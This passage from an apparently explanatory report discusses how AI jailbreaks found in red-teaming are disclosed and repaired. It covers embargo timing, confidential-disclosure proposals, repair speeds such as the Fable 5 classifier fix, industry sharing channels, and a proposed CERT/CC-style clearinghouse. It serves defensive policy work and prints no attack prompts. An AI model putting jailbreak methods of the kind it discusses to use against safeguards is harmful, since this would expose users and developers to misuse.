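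In software security, the usual compromise was a temporary embargo. Whoever found a flaw said nothing publicly for a few months while the company prepared a fix, but could privately warn others affected. A shorter embargo might be enough for a hosted model, because customers don't need time to install the fix. An embargo offers little protection for open-weight models, because their developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

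It is harder to decide when to publish a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. If the finder publishes as soon as the fastest company has fixed it, the other companies' customers can still use it for harm. Waiting for every company to fix it lets the slowest one delay publication indefinitely. A fixed deadline for all of them limits the delay, but a model may still be vulnerable when the deadline passes.

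Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential while letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a reasonable deadline has passed. Their proposed NDAs would also allow warnings to governments and other affected developers. This would preserve much of the benefit of publication, though a skilled reader might reconstruct a simple method even from a general description.

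### How fast developers repair jailbreaks

Developers publish too little data to calculate a typical repair time. The best-documented case is Fable 5, where Anthropic had a new classifier running about three weeks after Amazon tested the model. Resilient Cyber says CAISI independently verified the 99% success rate that Anthropic claims for this classifier, but cites no CAISI document. Three weeks may not be typical, because Anthropic was under exceptional pressure to finish. The model was also offline for most of that time, so Anthropic didn't have to rush out a partial fix to protect the public.

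OpenAI worked on the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that AISI reported before launch, but it didn't publish how long each repair took. FAR.AI also tests models for several developers before release. In Gleave's experience, the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. The known repairs were probably quicker than average, since a developer has more reason to announce a quick fix than a slow one.

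A quick fix may also block only the exact prompt that was reported. CNAS wants the government to reproduce each reported attack and variants of it, which would better test whether a fix works.

Rival developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum's private channel, which Meserole told Congress covers vulnerabilities as well as threats. The members' information-sharing agreement dates from March 2025, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The public can't see how often members use the channel to report jailbreaks or how quickly recipients respond, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask members to publish this information. Members sometimes alert each other, as Amazon did when it warned Anthropic about Fable 5, though Amazon also took the matter to the White House.

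The channel may not reach companies outside the Forum. If a jailbreak works on both Claude and Grok, a warning among members could lead Anthropic to fix it while SpaceXAI remains unaware. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and publish how long each model took to fix. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI weaknesses into CERT/CC's process.

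FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to take part. A full clearinghouse would also need excellent security, because one theft of its records of unrepaired jailbreaks could give an attacker working methods for several companies' models.
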